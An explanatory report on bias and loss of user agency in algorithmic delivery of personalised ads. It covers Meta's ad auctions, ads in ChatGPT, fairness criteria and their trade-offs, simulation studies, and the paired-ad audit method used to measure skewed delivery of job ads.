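# Bias and loss of agency in algorithmic delivery of personalised advertising

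## How a personalised ad is chosen, and who has a say in it

Personalised advertising means choosing ads for each person using data about them, rather than showing the same ad to everyone who reads a newspaper or watches a channel. It pays for most of the popular services on the internet, including Facebook, Instagram and Google Search, and since February 2026 it has paid for part of ChatGPT. Software chooses each ad just before it appears.

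Over the past decade, journalists, civil-rights groups and researchers have raised two objections to this arrangement. The first is that ads for jobs, homes, loans and courses ("opportunity ads") can reach men and women, or Black and white people, in very different proportions, even when the advertiser asked to reach everyone. The second is that people have few ways to find out how a company chose the ads they see, or to change the result. Both objections depend on the details of how platforms sell and place ads.

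### From purchase to screen

Suppose a logistics firm near Columbus, Ohio, needs warehouse staff and pays a recruiter to advertise the jobs on Facebook and Instagram. The firm is the vendor, the business whose offer the ad promotes. The recruiter is the advertiser, who buys and sets up the ad. In a small business, the same person is often both vendor and advertiser. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the platform.

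The recruiter starts by filling in a form with the ad's text, picture and link, the audience, and a bid or budget (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). Meta also asks for an objective, such as clicks or app installs, which it uses "to decide which people get your ad", according to its developer page *Bidding overview* (updated June 2026). A recruiter who asks for clicks gets an audience of people likely to click. That audience may be quite different from the one they would get by asking for reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

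In ad targeting, the advertiser decides who is eligible to see the ad. For most products, the advertiser can select people by age, gender, place and interests. Meta removed many of these options for job ads, first in the United States, after a 2019 settlement with civil-rights organisations. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), advertisers of housing, jobs or credit may not select by age, by gender or by interests that appear to describe a protected group, and any area they select must have a radius of at least 15 miles. A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. The recruiter can still select a wide area around Columbus and use whatever categories Meta allows.

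Everything after that is ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which eligible people see the ad. It has to choose because a few hundred dollars won't pay to show the ad to all of them.

Each time an eligible person scrolls towards a free slot, Meta gathers the ads whose advertisers have made that person eligible. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, describes the machinery: a retrieval system named Andromeda, which Meta unveiled in December 2024, cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while the page loads, and a second model, GEM, handles the ranking. An ad can therefore drop out before it competes on price at all. The survivors go into an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule that settles it:

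**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action, which its models base on data such as past clicks, Pages the person has engaged with and apps they have installed. The quality score rates the ad itself, using feedback from people who viewed or hid it and warning signs such as sensational language. The ad with the highest total wins the slot. Imana and colleagues add the quality score to the product of the first two terms. Meta is less specific in its own paper, where it multiplies the first two and then "takes into account" quality.

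Suppose the recruiter bids $20 per application, and Meta's models give Ben a 0.2% chance of applying and Ann a 0.1% chance. The job ad is worth 4 cents for Ben and 2 cents for Ann. A shoe shop bids $1 per click, and each of them has a 3% chance of clicking, so its ad is worth 3 cents for either. If the quality scores are equal, Ben sees the warehouse job and Ann sees shoes. Nobody at the firm, the recruiter's office or Meta made a decision about Ann, but if the models predict lower application rates for women generally, many other women will miss the job ad in the same way.

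Ali and colleagues note that, in practice, platforms also avoid showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and may spread a budget over the campaign instead of spending it at once. Facebook has also changed what it means by "action rate". In 2019 its documents defined the rate by how users in general responded to an ad, and put the prediction about the individual user under "quality and relevance". By 2023 the action rate was the prediction about the individual. Other companies run similar auctions. Google tells advertisers that it runs a new auction for every search, so an ad may appear for one search and not for the next.

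The recruiter sees almost none of this. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula and Meta makes none of them available to the advertiser, who generally sets a budget and lets the platform bid. An advertiser can set a maximum bid, but Meta combines it with the bidding strategy and the probability of a result to compute an "effective bid", so the recruiter still doesn't know what bid entered the auction. The recruiter does get a report of impressions (the number of times the ad appeared), reach and clicks. When Ali and colleagues did their work, Facebook broke these down by age, gender and region but not by race, so a recruiter had no figures showing whether the ad had reached Black and white residents equally.

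### Lists, lookalikes and proxies

Advertisers of ordinary products can also use their own data. On Meta's platforms, they can create a custom audience, a set of specific people they identify by uploading contact details or by putting a tracking pixel (a snippet of code that reports visitors) on a website. Meta can then build a lookalike audience of other people who share the qualities that members of the custom audience have in common.

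Meta does not let advertisers use lookalike audiences for job ads, because these can reproduce imbalances in the original list. The warehouse, for example, would probably start with a list of its current staff. If most of them are men, many of the traits they share will be ones that men on Facebook tend to have, so the new audience will be mostly male even if nobody chose to target men.

Data that stand in for race or sex in this way are called proxies. Postcodes are the familiar American example, because so many neighbourhoods are segregated. *Transparency*, a New York University lecture on online ad delivery by Stoyanovich and Wood, reproduces a scale that Datta and colleagues drew up in 2018. An advertiser can select on gender itself, on a trait chosen because it correlates with gender, on a trait known to correlate with gender but chosen for another reason, or on a trait whose correlation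 with gender nobody has noticed. The intent to select by gender decreases along the scale, but the resulting audience may be the same. A recruiter who targets people interested in forklifts could be doing the second or the third, and the campaign's settings would look the same either way.

Removing sensitive data does not remove the proxies for it. When Meta withdrew lookalikes for housing, job and credit ads, it offered a substitute, Special Ad Audiences, which matched people on their online behaviour while ignoring age, gender and ZIP code. Meta later dropped this too, saying that advertisers might misuse it, and Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that found demographic bias persisting in the tool. Meta says it also checks the models that deliver such ads in the United States and Canada, and removes any inputs it finds that use self-reported traits, have names that suggest a protected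 trait, or are among the interest categories it gave up in 2019. This will remove an input named "gender", but not data on viewing habits from which a model can infer gender.

### Skew, bias and discrimination

A skew is a measured difference between the make-up of the people who saw an ad and that of a stated baseline, so the figure means little without the baseline. Suppose that 70% of the people who saw the warehouse ad were men. That is a skew of 20 percentage points relative to the adults living inside the circle, about half of whom are men, but it might be no skew at all relative to the people who already do warehouse work in the area.

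Stoyanovich and Wood quote a passage in which Ali and colleagues decline to call skew wrong in itself. A mostly female audience for cosmetics ads may reinforce a stereotype, they write, but is unlikely to have legal consequences, while a similar skew in job or housing ads is potentially unlawful.

Bias means that the skew has a systematic source in the data, the model, the auction or the advertiser's choices. Meta distinguishes two cases. In the first, the models are wrong, for instance because they learned from too narrow a range of people and so underestimate women's interest in warehouse work. Engineers can try to fix that. In the second, the models correctly predict who will click, but the clicks themselves may reflect past exclusion. Meta's example is women who have had fewer role models in physics and so express less interest in physics careers. A more accurate model does not fix this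 second problem and may well make the skew larger.

Discrimination is a legal or moral judgement. Disparate treatment, one of the two main forms that American law recognises, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A recruiter who told Meta not to show a job ad to women would be doing this.

Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Showing job ads to the people most likely to click could have this effect if it kept most women from seeing the ads and the business could not sufficiently justify the practice.

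Federal agencies first screen for the latter in hiring by dividing one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the other's, and they treat a result under 80% as a warning. Stoyanovich and Wood work through an online advertising case with a result of 77%. The imaginary warehouse ad would have a result of 43% against a half-male baseline. But the agencies built the test for hiring decisions, and whether and how far the law applies to showing an ad is a separate question.

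### The choices move to the platform

Advertisers used to make more of these decisions themselves. Rijo dates the change to April 2021, when Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users and Meta lost much of the data that connected an ad to a later purchase. Meta used its own models to estimate the missing connections, and built the results into Advantage+, a set of automated tools launched from 2022. In a fully automated campaign, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and material for the ads, and Meta's software determines who sees which version, where, and at what price.

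Advertisers can still enter audience settings when Advantage+ is switched on, but Rijo explains that these become suggestions, and that in practice only the location and minimum age remain hard limits. A campaign counts as Advantage+ only while its budget, audience and placement (the apps and pages where the ad may run) all meet the conditions for automation.

Meta has been reducing the manual options at the same time. In January 2025 it removed the setting that let advertisers exclude people with particular interests. According to MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*, Meta argued that the median cost per conversion (a sale or other wanted result) improved by 22.6% without such exclusions. That figure is Meta's own and doesn't show whether the audience changed. From June 2025 Meta merged many separate interests into broader groups. Its developer log, *Version 24.0*,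 extends this change to every version of its ad-buying interface on 6 January 2026. Jon Loomer warned in *Detailed Targeting Announcement* that campaigns still using the retired options would stop running on 15 January. A few weeks later he wrote, in *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, that advertisers' detailed targeting choices mostly act as suggestions.

Meta continued to reduce advertisers' control over their ads in 2026. In June, it presented a system for which advertisers only need to provide context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In August, it removed the option to exclude placements, so brands could no longer decide which apps carried their ads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*). In October, it partly reversed direction. It published revised guidance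 on how to keep a degree of control over placement (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance*) and added a feature that lets outside companies' tools set age ranges and gender for different elements of one campaign (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers creative targeting for ads*).

For opportunity ads, the rules against discriminatory targeting, like automation, take choices from the advertiser and leave more to delivery. The Columbus recruiter cannot exclude women, as the rule intends. But the recruiter also cannot use the gender setting to have Meta show the ad to more women if the report shows it skewing towards men.

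Conversations with chatbots are the newest data used to choose ads. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise posts and ads, a change it announced that October (Meta, 2025). According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a comparison of old and new privacy policies, the data include prompts, responses, requested actions and feedback, along with information that other people give the AI about a user. In 2026 Meta began to promote privacy as a feature of its AI assistant, Muse. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, called this a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data.

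OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. The ads appear below the answers. OpenAI's page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Bids count for more when the ad suits the conversation, and the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Advertisers set a maximum bid and can write "context hints" about the conversations they would like to appear in, though OpenAI does not promise to follow them. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users that it chooses ads using the current conversation and, if they leave personalisation on, past chats and stored memories. It also says that ads run on systems separate from the chat model and do not influence its answers. This is compatible with *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And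 Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), which describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the auction.

Advertisers can also use contact lists in ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports second-hand that the news site 404 Media bought ads there in October 2026 and found that advertisers could upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs. OpenAI replied that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear, that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched, and that a list must match at least 25,000 users before advertisers can use it to include people in an ad's audience. Below that threshold, 404 Media reported, advertisers can use a list only to exclude the people on it. This ability to exclude people matters more than the limit on including them to anyone worried about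 who misses an ad. OpenAI's page for users mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining that these can include a contact list.

### Who gains, who loses and who could act

Stoyanovich and Wood ask who benefits from a skewed ad, who is harmed by it and who can do something about it. The vendor may gain customers or applicants. Meta's case for personalisation in *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) relies on small businesses that may not be able to market themselves on broadcast media. But the vendor loses if good applicants never hear of the job. It can ask its recruiter for the breakdown by age and gender, and can also advertise elsewhere.

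Automation saves the advertiser labour and, if the platforms' figures are accurate, money. But the advertiser may have to answer for an audience it did not choose. It still writes the ad and picks the objective, and both affect who sees the ad.

The platform earns money from the sale. Stoyanovich and Wood put Google's American advertising revenue for 2020 at roughly $40 billion. The platform also faces legal and reputational risk. It is best able to diagnose and correct a skew because only it can see the bids, the predictions and the competing ads together. Outsiders can seldom say with confidence who caused a skew. The lecture lists four possible causes: the platform may have programmed it, the advertiser may have targeted it, rival advertisers may have outbid the recruiter for women, or the models may have learned from past differences in how men and women responded.

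A person who sees the ad gets an offer that may be useful and a free or low-priced service. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* makes this argument for the company's own ads, which it says help fund its free and low-cost plans. But the person's data is used, and they see a narrower range of what is on offer. Someone who never sees the ad may benefit just as much from the free service, but loses an opportunity without learning that it existed.

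### Knowing, changing, contesting

Agency here means a person's ability to know how a company chooses their ads, to change that choice, and to contest it. The companies provide ways to do all three, but some are weaker than others.

Some platforms have a button that gives users some explanation of why they are seeing an ad. Meta states in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that its "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature covers all ads on both services, and ChatGPT has an equivalent, "About this ad". Ben can use Meta's feature to learn which kinds of activity may have led the company to think the job would interest him, but not to see the calculation that decided the auction if Meta withholds the values used in it even from the advertiser who paid.

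Users have the most options when they want to change how their ads are chosen. Meta lets people adjust their ad preferences and hide particular advertisers. On ChatGPT, OpenAI lets them turn off personalisation, stop past chats from being used and delete their ad data, which leaves them with ads based on the current conversation. To remove ads altogether, they can either pay or accept a lower message limit and lose tools such as image generation. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so whether people receive them has also depended on where they live.

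Contesting is the weakest of the three. Both companies let people report an ad. OpenAI's stated grounds are that the ad is misleading, unsafe, inappropriate or against policy. These all concern an ad that has appeared, so they wouldn't cover a complaint from Ann that a job ad went to Ben and not to her.

Ann would also have nothing to click on, because the buttons for explaining, hiding and reporting an ad appear only on ads she has been shown. The exception is Meta's Ad Library, a public archive where anyone, with or without an account, can search the ads now running, including housing, job and credit ads aimed at other people. The archive helps if she is already looking for warehouse work and thinks to search there, but it does little if she would have considered the job only after seeing an ad for it.

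## What theory and simulation say about unequal delivery

The recruiter made Ann eligible for the warehouse ad, but three things can still keep it from her. Meta's models may predict that she is less likely to click than Ben. Other advertisers may be willing to pay more to reach her. Or women may actually click on warehouse ads less often than men (a lower baseline response rate), so that even an accurate model favours Ben. Ali and colleagues treat predicted relevance and competition in the ad market as separate causes of skew.

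In a model, researchers can set the predictions and rival bids, change one at a time, and work out who sees the ad.

### A small difference in clicks, a total difference in audience

Suppose the recruiter now bids $10 per click, and Meta predicts a click from 2% of the men and 1.8% of the women who see the ad. If all quality scores are zero, the ad is worth $0.20 for a man and $0.18 for a woman. One rival ad, worth $0.15 for a man and $0.19 for a woman, competes for every slot. The job ad therefore wins all the slots for men and none of the slots for women.

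Neither cause alone would have produced this result. If Meta predicted 2% for women as well, the job ad would be worth $0.20 for them and would beat the rival. If the rival were worth only $0.15 for women, as it is for men, the job ad would beat it with a value of $0.18.

Competition alone can make an ad's delivery unequal when a rival competes more strongly for one group. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) describes two advertisers with similar bids and budgets. One targets only women, for example to sell clothes, and the other advertises a job to everybody. The first advertiser takes up slots in front of women, so the job ad goes disproportionately to men. This is usually called competitive spillover.

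On a real platform the split would rarely be total, since rivals vary by slot and predictions vary by person. But any auction that always gives the slot to the highest value can turn a small difference in value into a large difference in delivery. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, tested this on bids from Yahoo's search auctions and found that two users could get very different ads even when advertisers valued them almost identically.

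There are two ways to make the warehouse ad's audience equal by changing the bids:

| Bid for men / women | Job ad's value for men (rival: $0.15) | Job ad's value for women (rival: $0.19) | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | $0.20 | $0.18 | All the men |
| $10 / $10.60 | $0.20 | $0.191 | Everyone |
| $7.40 / $10 | $0.148 | $0.18 | Nobody |

The last row is an example of leveling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Men and women are treated equally there because nobody in either group hears about the job.

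Suppose a regulator told the platform to equalise the audience without saying how. Giving a woman's slot to the job ad loses one cent of value ($0.19 minus $0.18), while taking the job ad away from a man loses five cents. With equal numbers of men and women, a platform minimising its loss would show the job ad to the women as well. But if the rival ad were worth more than $0.23 for women, including each woman would lose more than five cents, and it would be cheaper to stop showing the job ad to the men.

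### Fair parts, unfair whole

The result in this example can be unfair even if nobody treats women unfairly, and even without an auction. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved a general version of this in *Fairness Under Composition*. They start from individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of each outcome. Formally, the difference between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between them on a scale chosen for that purpose. Two equally skilled workers are at distance zero for a job ad, even if only one has a baby. They are far apart for a nappy ad, so the seller may fairly prefer the parent.

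Suppose the nappy seller bids for the parent 80% of the time and for the other worker 20% of the time. The job advertiser bids for each of them 50% of the time, and the nappy ad wins whenever both bid. The parent sees the job ad only when the job advertiser bids and the nappy seller doesn't, so the chance is (1 − 0.8) × 0.5, or 10%. For the other worker it is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5, or 40%. The other worker is therefore four times as likely to see the job ad, even though the two are equally qualified and both advertisers behaved fairly.

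Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two kinds of ad for which people can differ at all, there are bidding rules that are fair separately but unfair together. This holds whatever method the platform uses to choose between two willing advertisers. The theorem doesn't show that most real bidding rules combine unfairly, but Dwork and Ilvento think the problem is common and cite field studies that are consistent with it.

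Their simplest remedy is a lottery. The platform first picks at random which kind of ad could fill the slot, then asks only that advertiser whether it wants to reach this person. If both kinds are equally likely to be picked, both workers have a 25% chance of seeing the job ad. But more slots go unfilled. The parent sees one of the two ads 65% of the time, down from 90% without the lottery.

Correcting for gender alone can also hide the problem. If the job advertiser notices that its ad reaches few women and raises its bids for all women, it will win mostly those without young children, because the nappy seller still outbids it for new mothers. Overall delivery to women and men then looks equal, but new mothers still miss the ad. The job advertiser may have no way to notice, since it often lacks data on who is a parent, and collecting that data may be illegal. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that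 tests of individual components cannot establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

Chawla and Jagadeesan try to stop the auction from magnifying small differences. In their designs, advertisers have to bid similar amounts for similar people, and the platform has to turn similar bids into similar chances of seeing each ad. A simple rule shows each ad with a probability proportional to its value. In the warehouse example, 57% of men (0.20 ÷ 0.35) and 49% of women (0.18 ÷ 0.37) would then see the job ad, instead of all of the men and none of the women. But under this rule, low-value ads can take most of the slots when there are many advertisers. Their alternative starts every ad at a 100% chance of being shown, then reduces those chances, mostly for the least valuable ads, until they add up to 100%. One version guarantees at least three-quarters of the value that an ordinary auction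 would produce, however many advertisers take part. On the Yahoo data, the method kept over 90% of that value across a wide range of settings.

This does not correct bids that are unfair to begin with. Chawla and Jagadeesan imagine an auditor who checks advertisers. On Meta, the platform usually places the bids and also predicts clicks, so the auditor would have to check the platform's bids and predictions.

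Celis and colleagues have the platform directly limit the outcome by setting a minimum and maximum share of each ad's audience that can come from each group. An algorithm then calculates how much to add to or subtract from each advertiser's bids for each group to maximise the platform's revenue within those limits. (The extra 60 cents for women in the warehouse example is one such adjustment.) On Yahoo keyword bids from 2002–03, even exact balance reduced the platform's revenue by less than 5%. But the data did not record whether users were men or women, so Celis and colleagues used pairs of related keywords to stand in for two groups. To use the method, a platform must also know which group each user belongs to.

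### Four meanings of fair delivery

Celis and colleagues leave the platform to decide which shares are fair. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, compares several criteria from research on fair algorithms, of which three matter most here:

- **Statistical parity:** the same share of each group's eligible members sees the ad.
- **Equality of opportunity:** among the people who would click on the ad if they saw it, the same share of each group sees it.
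- **Predictive parity:** among the people who do see the ad, the same share of each group clicks.

When response rates differ between groups, no ad can satisfy all three unless it reaches nobody who would click. This follows from counting a group's clicks in two ways. One can start from the people who saw the ad and ask what share of them clicked, or start from the people who would click and ask what share of them saw it. Dividing both counts by the size of the group gives:

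**share who see the ad × click rate among them = baseline response rate × share of would-be clickers who see the ad**

Statistical parity makes the first term equal for men and women, predictive parity makes the second equal, and equality of opportunity makes the last equal. If all three are equal, the baseline response rates must be equal too.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 men and 50 out of 1,000 women would click on the warehouse ad, and Meta can identify them all. Showing the ad to exactly those 150 people satisfies equality of opportunity and predictive parity, but 10% of the men see it and only 5% of the women. To reach statistical parity, Meta could also show the ad to 50 women who won't click, which lowers the women's click rate to 50% while the men's stays at 100%. Or it could show the ad to 50 fewer men, so that only half of the interested men see it but all of the interested women do.

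The choice between statistical parity and equality of opportunity depends largely on why fewer women click on ads for warehouse jobs. Statistical parity wastes the recruiter's money and the women's attention if they have considered the work and don't want it. But if they have rarely seen such jobs offered to people like them, equality of opportunity perpetuates the effect of that history, because it counts only those who would already click. Equality of opportunity is also hard to check, since nobody can observe whether someone would have clicked on an ad they weren't shown.

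Predictive parity is the weakest protection of the three. An ad that reaches all 100 interested men and one interested woman satisfies it. Baumann also notes that the most profitable way to satisfy it is sometimes to show the ad to the members of a group who are least likely to click.

Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, want to allow for people's preferences while preventing discrimination. They imagine a careers fair with three equally qualified students, each of whom most wants an interview with a different employer. Individual fairness requires that all three have similar odds of each interview, so it rules out giving each student their favourite. Envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefer another person's outcome to their own, would allow this but would also stop the organisers from giving a scarce interview to a qualified student if an unqualified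 one wanted it too.

Preference-informed fairness compares each person's outcome with everyone else's. In each comparison, the person's outcome must either be as close to the other's as individual fairness requires, or be one they prefer to some outcome that would have been close enough. A parent who is qualified for a technology job but would rather see toy ads can therefore see more of them. A parent who would rather see the job ad must have about the same chance of seeing it as an equally qualified person without children.

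The gain can be large. Kim and colleagues construct cases with k kinds of ad and evenly divided tastes, in which individual fairness cuts users' total satisfaction by a factor of k. They also show that their criterion can leave people worse off. In their counterexample, everyone wants the same ad, but the platform earns almost twice as much by showing one worthless ad to half the users and a different worthless ad to the rest. No user prefers another's ad, so the arrangement counts as fair. They suggest adding a minimum level of user welfare.

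A harder problem for advertising is that the platform has to know what people prefer. Kim and colleagues assume that it does, and leave how it would learn this to later work. If Meta inferred preferences from clicks, it could use Ann's past interest in shoes to justify not showing her the job.

### What equality costs, and who pays

Baumann first published the advertising part of the thesis in 2024, with Sapiezynski, Heitz and Hannák. They simulated a platform that decides, for each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, whether to show an opportunity ad or use the slot for something else. Showing the ad earns the value of a click multiplied by that person's chance of clicking. The alternative earns a fixed amount, which can be higher for women than for men. With no fairness rule, the platform shows the opportunity ad whenever:

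**chance of clicking > value of the alternative ÷ value of a click**

Most simulated people are very unlikely to click and a few are very likely to. The average chance for men is about 4.8%. Baumann and colleagues assume that the platform knows each person's true chance of clicking, that a click from a man is worth the same as a click from a woman, and that the advertiser has not targeted either group. They ran every setting 30 times.

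When men and women were identical, delivery was fair by all the criteria and fairness required no trade-off. When only competition differed, fewer women than men saw the ad, and correcting the skew under any one criterion also corrected it under the others.

When response rates differed between groups, the revenue the platform lost depended heavily on the fairness criterion. In the most extreme case, where women's average chance of clicking was 0.5%, statistical parity cost the platform 4% of what it would otherwise have earned from those slots. Predictive parity cost about 0.01%, and equality of opportunity also cost almost nothing. These two criteria cost so little because the unconstrained platform already came close to meeting them, so enforcing them hardly changed who saw the ad. The costs also rose when people were more likely to click in general.

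Leveling down appeared when competition for women was strong. The platform's cheapest way to comply was to show the ad to fewer men, which hurt men without helping women. When a click was worth 0.2 and the alternative was worth 0.03 for men, the platform showed the ad to nobody once the alternative was worth about 0.35 for women.

Baumann and colleagues then added a rule that the ad must appear as many times as it would have without any fairness requirement. This prevented leveling down. Women saw the ad more often, men saw it less often, and the platform earned less than it did under the fairness requirement alone. Baumann and colleagues warn that only regulation would stop a real platform from recovering the lost revenue by charging advertisers more.

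Advertisers already pay extra when they correct the skew themselves. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a case study of budget splitting (dividing an ad's budget among separate campaigns, each aimed at one group), describes a cost premium for such narrow targeting. The warehouse example shows how such a premium can arise. If the winner of a slot pays what the runner-up would have paid, showing the ad to a man costs $0.15 and showing it to a woman costs $0.19. With $300, the recruiter can then reach either 2,000 men or about 880 men and 880 women, which is a 12% smaller audience.

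Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace leveling down to the way researchers measure fairness. If a measure records only the gap between two groups, closing the gap counts as success whether one group rises or the other falls. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default", and they find that the field does not do the analysis needed to justify it. Some philosophers hold that equality is worth having even when it benefits no one. For a job ad, that would mean defending a result in which fewer people hear about the job and nobody gains. With an ad for a predatory loan, though, the people who stop seeing it are better off. A regulator would therefore need to know how many people in each group saw an ad and whether seeing it benefited them, as well as the ratio between the groups.

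### Equal exposure, unequal understanding

All of these criteria count the people who see an ad or click on it. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, argue that ads also carry concepts, and that a group can lack concepts it needs even when its members see as many ads as everyone else. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people are wronged because they lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience.

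Quaresmini and colleagues describe two ways ad delivery could cause this. In deprivation, useful information never reaches a group. For instance, campaigns about preventing Alzheimer's disease often target older people, so a younger person with early symptoms may not recognise them. In distortion, people see the same narrow message so often that it misleads them. Repeated ads with broad checklists of ADHD symptoms, for example, can encourage viewers to diagnose themselves.

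Their criterion for a hermeneutically fair ad has two parts. The same share of each group must see the ad, which is statistical parity again. Among the people who would understand the ad, the same share of each group must also see it. They also add a penalty to Baumann's model. It rises when the platform withholds the ad or shows it to someone who doesn't understand it, and falls when the platform shows it to someone who does.

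In simulations with 100 runs per setting, the platform's payoff under fairness rules was 98–100% of its payoff without them. The rules also brought the gap in exposure between the two groups close to zero, from more than ten percentage points in some settings.

These results are a weak test of the theory. Quaresmini and colleagues multiplied the new cost by 0.01 before including it in the platform's payoff. In three of their four scenarios, the penalty for withholding the ad was 0.2, so it counted as only 0.002, while the alternative ad was typically worth 0.03 or 0.05. The modest price of fairness therefore applies to a platform that gives little weight to understanding. When they gave understanding a large weight without requiring equal shares, delivery could become heavily concentrated on the disadvantaged group. The model also allows each person to see the ad at most once, so it can't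 represent the repeated exposure that is supposed to cause distortion.

The evidence from real people is weaker still. It comes from surveys done in 1986–87 to evaluate advertising about AIDS, long before algorithms delivered ads. Heterosexual respondents reported less exposure to the campaign than homosexual respondents did, and reported changes in behaviour did not increase steadily with exposure. People who thought the coverage too sensational were also less worried about AIDS. Quaresmini and colleagues treat this as consistent with distortion, but acknowledge that people who were already less worried may have been more likely to call the coverage sensational. The survey question was also about newspaper reporting, not the ads. The surveys did not measure the chance that a person understands an ad, which is central to the theory. Quaresmini and colleagues describe the data as illustrative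 and propose a controlled study that would measure understanding directly. So far, the claim that equal exposure can leave a group without the concepts it needs is plausible, but there is little evidence for it from online ads.

### The same audience from different causes

Unlike data from a live platform, a simulation lets Baumann and colleagues know whether a simulated woman would have clicked on an ad she never saw, and repeat the same auction with a different fairness rule. But they chose the click rates and prices themselves, so the 4% cost they found for statistical parity could be higher or lower on Instagram. They also left out the details of the auction, price differences within each group, and the ways advertisers might respond over time.

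A model cannot show what caused a particular skew either, because different causes can produce the same audience. In the warehouse example, the job ad reached only men because women were slightly less likely to click and the rival ad was worth more for them. Now suppose the rival ad is worth $0.15 for everyone and Meta predicts that only 1.4% of women will click on the job ad. The job ad is then worth $0.14 for a woman, so it loses and again only men see it. If the prediction is wrong and women would click as often as men, correcting it would help the women, the recruiter and Meta. If the prediction is right, somebody has to pay for an equal audience. The recruiter's report would look the same in either case, so to tell the two cases apart, researchers have to buy ads on the platform and change one thing at a time.

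## What controlled experiments on live platforms found

Researchers outside a platform can't see its bids or predictions, but they can buy ads like any other advertiser and read the reports on who saw them. In a paired-ad audit, they run two ads that differ in only one respect, so they can trace a difference in audience to the platform. Ali and colleagues introduced the method in 2019. Earlier researchers had found skewed ads but could not determine what caused the skew.

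### Skew without a known cause

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Latanya Sweeney (2013) searched Google for people's names. Ads suggesting that the person had an arrest record were more likely to appear with names given mostly to Black babies than with those given mostly to white babies. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used simulated browsers in place of real people and varied the gender on the Google account. Female accounts received fewer ads related to high-paying jobs.

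Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) explain in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* why neither study could identify the cause. Rival advertisers and users' own activity also affect which ads appear, and neither design could separate their effects from those of Google's algorithm.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, bought ads promoting careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and set the targeting to be neutral between men and women. This ruled out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of any difference in who saw the ads. More men than women saw them, even though Facebook had more female users and women clicked at higher rates, so a lack of interest among women is unlikely to explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women cost more to reach, so an ad is more likely to lose the auctions for them. Ali and colleagues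 set out to test this idea and whether Facebook's own predictions also contributed.

### How a paired-ad audit works

To test whether Facebook delivers ads for warehouse jobs differently to Black and white people, an auditor needs a second ad for comparison, say for office work, and an audience whose race they know. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so auditors use public voter records, which in North Carolina include each voter's name, address and race.

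The auditor might pick 15,000 Black voters from around Raleigh and 15,000 white voters from around Charlotte, and upload them together as one custom audience. Facebook reports where people saw each ad, so the auditor counts viewers in Raleigh as Black and viewers in Charlotte as white. Some people on the list will be travelling or will have moved, so the auditor leaves out views from anywhere else. In Ali and colleagues' tests, those views made up about 10% of delivery.

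Both ads start at the same time, with the same audience, objective and budget. The auditor then repeats the test with a "flipped" audience of white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte. The apparent racial skew will change direction if it arose because people in Raleigh are more interested in warehouse work, but will stay the same if it follows race.

For each ad, the auditor divides the number of Black viewers by the number of Black and white viewers together. The skew is the difference between the two shares. A statistical test then compares that difference with the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

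**Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers, and s is the share for both ads combined. If Z is above 1.96, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The threshold is 1.64 if the auditor predicted the direction of the skew in advance. Suppose 55% of the warehouse ad's viewers and 48% of the office ad's viewers are Black. With 1,000 viewers for each ad, Z is 3.1. With only 100 for each, Z is 1.0, and the same seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

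The auditor compares the two ads' audiences with each other rather than with the even split in the uploaded list. More Black users may be online that day, or other advertisers may bid more for white users. Either could give both ads an audience that is 60% Black, and the auditor would then record no skew.

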